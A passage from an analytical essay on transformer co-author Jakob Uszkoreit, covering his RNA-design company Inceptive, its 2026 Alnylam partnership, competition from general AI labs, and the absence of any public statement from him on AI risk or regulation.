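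This evidence doesn't establish that Uszkoreit held either view. Gomez said they all hoped for a replacement, but he conceded to VentureBeat that they might differ on when it would come, and perhaps on whether it would come at all. The Universal Transformer shares parameters in the way Gomez wanted, and it shows that Uszkoreit was trying to improve the original transformer design within about a year of that design's publication. But it kept self-attention, so it isn't evidence that he wanted to replace the transformer altogether.

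Jones's point has held up well. The leading models of late 2026 still appear to be transformers, though the makers of the closed ones publish too little to confirm this. The six open models that Guan and colleagues tested are all transformers. Some newer designs are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, replaces standard attention in three of every four layers with a mechanism that needs less computation and carries a running memory forward, much as an RNN does. This addresses Gomez's complaint about long texts. Jones decided in 2025 to do far less research on transformers. His company, Sakana AI, developed the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent design with built-in adaptive computation, but it has not replaced the transformer in large language models.

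## What he said about AI's benefits and risks

The benefit of AI that Uszkoreit talks about most is better medicine. He told the Financial Times that Inceptive was "by far the best way" to build on his previous decade's work "to improve and maybe even save people's lives". He was talking about his own research, but the mission statement on Inceptive's website makes a broader claim. It expresses the belief that AI models "can do the greatest good for humanity" by learning how life works and designing new therapies.

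He traces his decision to found Inceptive to late 2020. According to VentureBeat, three events in quick succession moved him: trials showed that mRNA vaccines worked against Covid-19, DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes with a network inspired by the transformer, and he had a daughter. He felt a "moral obligation" to use transformers for vaccines and drugs. He told the trade site pharmaphorum it was "almost a moral obligation" and put AlphaFold a few weeks before the vaccine results, but Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November 2020, three weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's. He gave similar reasons at GTC, describing the work as part of his responsibility as a father, according to BlockTempo's transcript.

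He also expects benefits outside medicine. He told VentureBeat that AI was creating "a ton of value" in fields as different as weather forecasting and language understanding, and that basic findings in one field would probably help many of the others.

### From a specification to a molecule

Inceptive works with RNA, a chain of chemical letters written A, C, G and U. Messenger RNA (mRNA), the kind used in Covid vaccines, carries the instructions for a protein. The cell reads the letters in threes, and each triplet stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Most amino acids have several triplets, so many sequences produce the same protein. A fragment made of methionine, leucine, serine and lysine, which have 1, 6, 6 and 2 triplets, can be written in 1 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways. The coronavirus spike protein, with 1,273 amino acids, can be written in about 10⁶³² ways. The choice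 matters because some sequences last longer in the cell and yield more protein, but no laboratory could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

In the GTC passage that BlockTempo apparently misattributes to Jones, Uszkoreit describes biological software that begins as a specification of what a molecule should do, such as make a cell produce a particular protein. Deep learning then turns the specification into an RNA molecule, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. For a vaccine, the specification might be to produce as much of a viral protein as possible for two days without provoking a strong immune reaction to the RNA itself.

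In outline, the model learns from past experiments to estimate how well a sequence will behave. It then searches for sequences that encode the right protein and have high estimates, and the laboratory makes the best candidates and tests them in cells. If the model predicts that three sequences will yield 90, 80 and 50 units of protein, and the laboratory measures 40, 85 and 55, the average squared error is (50² + 5² + 5²) / 3 = 850, nearly all of it from the first sequence. Training on these results reduces the error, so the model gives sequences like the first a lower estimate in the next round. The laboratory tests are essential because searching for the highest estimates tends to find sequences that the model overrates. According to VentureBeat, Inceptive licenses its molecules to pharmaceutical companies, which put them through clinical trials.

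The comparison with a compiler is limited because a compiler works from a complete definition of the programming language and the processor, and nobody has such a definition of a human cell. The model's output is therefore a prediction that may be wrong, and an RNA that works well in a dish of cells may still fail in a patient's liver.

Uszkoreit saw a shortage of data as the main obstacle. He told VentureBeat that researchers had at least a few hundred thousand known protein structures to learn from but fewer than 2,000 validated RNA structures. Even a structure doesn't show how much protein a cell will make from an mRNA. In the answer apparently misattributed to Gomez, he acknowledges that a lot of public data exists but says a company still needs data that clearly show the effect it wants to model, giving protein expression and mRNA vaccines as examples. Inceptive uses lab workers and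 robots in Palo Alto to produce such data.

### Inceptive's record up to late 2026

The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Inceptive had already delivered AI-designed molecules for infectious disease vaccines to a large pharmaceutical company. This shows that Inceptive could go from a model to a physical product within about two years. But Murgia doesn't name the customer or the disease and gives no results, so her article isn't evidence that the molecules were better than ones designed by other means.

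The company's largest publicly announced step since then is in RNA interference, which does roughly the opposite of an mRNA vaccine. The drug is a short double-stranded RNA called an siRNA. Inside the cell, a group of proteins keeps one strand, about 21 letters long, and uses it to find and cut any messenger RNA with a matching sequence. The cell then makes less of the protein that the messenger RNA codes for, which helps if that protein causes disease.

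Alnylam, the leading company in this field, announced a partnership with Inceptive on 3 June 2026 (Alnylam, 2026). Inceptive's models are to predict which siRNAs will perform best in preclinical tests, and Alnylam will develop the most promising ones. The two companies will also explore new chemical modifications, which keep the molecules from breaking down in the body. A model could be especially useful for this work because modifications greatly increase the number of candidates. A messenger RNA of 2,000 letters has 1,980 stretches of 21 letters that an siRNA could target. With two chemical options at each position, a single strand can take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, forms, which brings the total to roughly 4 billion candidates.

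The companies value the deal at up to $2 billion, but Alnylam is committing only $30 million upfront, part of which buys shares in Inceptive. The rest of the $2 billion depends on preclinical, regulatory and sales milestones. Alnylam reports that in joint exploratory work the model achieved "exceptional performance within weeks" from relatively small datasets, but it gives no figures or comparison with other methods. The upfront payment is better evidence of the model's performance, because Alnylam has two decades of its own siRNA data and was in a good position to judge the model before paying.

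In the announcement, Uszkoreit says that life follows rules "of such complexity that only AI can learn them". This is hard to accept as it stands. Alnylam had discovered all six of its approved drugs before the partnership began, so people can evidently learn enough of the rules to make useful medicines. His case is stronger if he means that AI could find such drugs faster, or ones that people would miss.

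Neither Alnylam's announcement nor GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*, a 2026 article in a biotechnology trade magazine, mentions an Inceptive molecule in a clinical trial. Such a trial would have been worth mentioning in both, although a customer could be testing a molecule without naming its designer. Five years is not a long time in drug development. Alnylam was founded in 2002 and won its first approval in 2018.

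The rest of the field is also at an early stage. According to GEN, commentators have observed that few AI-designed drugs have reached the clinic. It quotes Dov Gertz, head of Converge Bio, as expecting no generatively designed molecule to reach patients "for another seven years". That is too pessimistic if it includes patients in trials, because Insilico Medicine published results in 2025 from a trial of rentosertib, a drug designed with generative AI, in 71 people with a lung disease. The forecast is more plausible for approved drugs. Rohan Ganesh, a partner at Obvious Ventures, which has invested in Inceptive, told GEN that an accurate model is "meaningless" if it doesn't change the pace or probability of success in the clinic. Inceptive has not yet publicly shown that its models change either.

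In the longer term, Uszkoreit wants therapies that are gentler, start earlier and are truly personalised, according to NYSE's *Inceptive CEO Jakob Uszkoreit on Designing Medicines That Work Like Life Itself*, a summary of an interview with him. Better design alone wouldn't be enough. A drug for people who are barely ill has to be shown to be very safe, which takes large, long trials, and a drug made for one patient can't go through an ordinary trial.

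### General-purpose models and the need for special data

Large AI companies are moving into drug discovery, so Inceptive may one day have to compete with general-purpose models. GEN reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery start-up with about ten people, for $400 million in 2026. Simon Barnett, a partner at Dimension, which had invested in Coefficient, says in the same article that biotech companies built around a technology need an informed view on whether the leading AI laboratories may eventually absorb it.

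General-purpose models have more material to learn from in some parts of biology than in others. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in May 2026 that his team had focused mainly on training Claude in fundamentals such as chemistry, structural biology and bioinformatics. A model can learn a good deal about proteins from published work, but Uszkoreit's figures on known structures suggest that it can learn much less about RNA.

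An RNA medicine also has to reach the right cells, survive there and act for the right length of time. A general-purpose model would also need measurements of all three, many of which exist only inside companies. Competition from the large AI companies therefore threatens Inceptive's models more than its data.

This fits the view of Jory Bell, an investor who told GEN that "the special sauce" is in the data rather than the model. If he is right, Inceptive's position is less secure than its technology suggests, because Alnylam owns the siRNA data in their partnership, Inceptive's biggest, and could later work with another developer. Uszkoreit's point that findings in one field can help others also applies to his competitors, who may gain as much as he does from progress in general language models. Inceptive's most durable advantage would be data from its own laboratory that nobody else has.

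### No recorded view on catastrophe, misuse or regulation

The closest Uszkoreit comes to a warning in the three retrospectives is a remark about efficiency, quoted by NVIDIA, on matching effort to the problem. Neither article quotes him on AI catastrophe, misuse or regulation. In BlockTempo's transcript of the panel, nobody discusses catastrophe or misuse, and the nearest anyone comes to a legal question is Polosukhin's passing reference to copyright.

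The simplest explanation is that nobody asked him. Nvidia's description of the session, as reposted by the technology non-profit Lifeboat Foundation, lists accelerated computing, AI's potential to transform industries and the need for new data among the topics, but no danger from AI. The two articles were about how the transformer was created and why its authors left Google. Murgia's feature appeared less than two months after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI, but she doesn't quote any of the authors on the subject. Since seven of them were available to her, the omission looks more like a decision about what the article should cover than a choice by each of them not to discuss it.

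This explanation is less complete for the panel. In BlockTempo's transcript, Huang tells his guests at the start that no topic is off limits, and near the end he asks whether they have questions for one another. Uszkoreit could have brought up risk at either point. He was also willing to talk about ethics, since he explained his company in terms of duty. But in the remarks the sources record, he spoke only of a duty to use the technology, not of a duty to hold it back.

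His comments on Google's caution are similar. Climateer Investing's *While Google Slept* (2024) reproduces the opening of an interview he gave to Ars Technica that October. In it, he says his team saw "pretty staggering" behaviour in language models around the time of the 2017 paper. He says Google didn't release them because of "conservatism around products" and because the team wasn't confident the models would make a compelling product. Google had cited safety and bias when it held back its chatbot Meena in 2020. "Conservatism" may cover such worries, but he doesn't name them. This is modest evidence that harm was not the first thing he thought of when he looked back on those years.

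He could also have taken a public position by signing a statement. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's statement that May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024, less than two weeks before the panel, scientists who use AI to design proteins published commitments on responsible research, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

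The coverage of Uszkoreit in the Financial Times, VentureBeat and GEN doesn't connect him with any of these statements, but that is far from proof that he didn't sign. The pause letter alone drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a journalist writing about a biotech company has little reason to look through them. In June 2026, a STAT newsletter headlined *AI titans push Congress for DNA safeguards* included an item on his work in RNA interference, but the two stories are separate, so the headline isn't evidence that he was one of the "titans". Even if he didn't sign, it would be hard to infer his views from that. Some people who took the risks seriously refused to sign the pause letter because they thought a pause was unworkable, and the 2024 commitments were about proteins, while Inceptive designs RNA.

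He may also have thought the subject had little to do with his own work. The molecules Inceptive designs for vaccines and RNA interference don't copy themselves or spread from person to person, so they would make poor weapons. That argument is weaker for the underlying models, because many viruses, including influenza and the coronavirus, have RNA genomes, and a model that predicts well how RNA behaves in cells might also help someone alter one. Uszkoreit doesn't make either argument in the three retrospectives.

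He was silent on risk mostly because nobody asked him about it. The panel and the Ars Technica interview slightly support the idea that he also didn't think it worth raising on those occasions. Neither explanation shows that he considers the risks small, since someone very worried about misuse could still have spent a few minutes on Huang's stage explaining why he had started a company.
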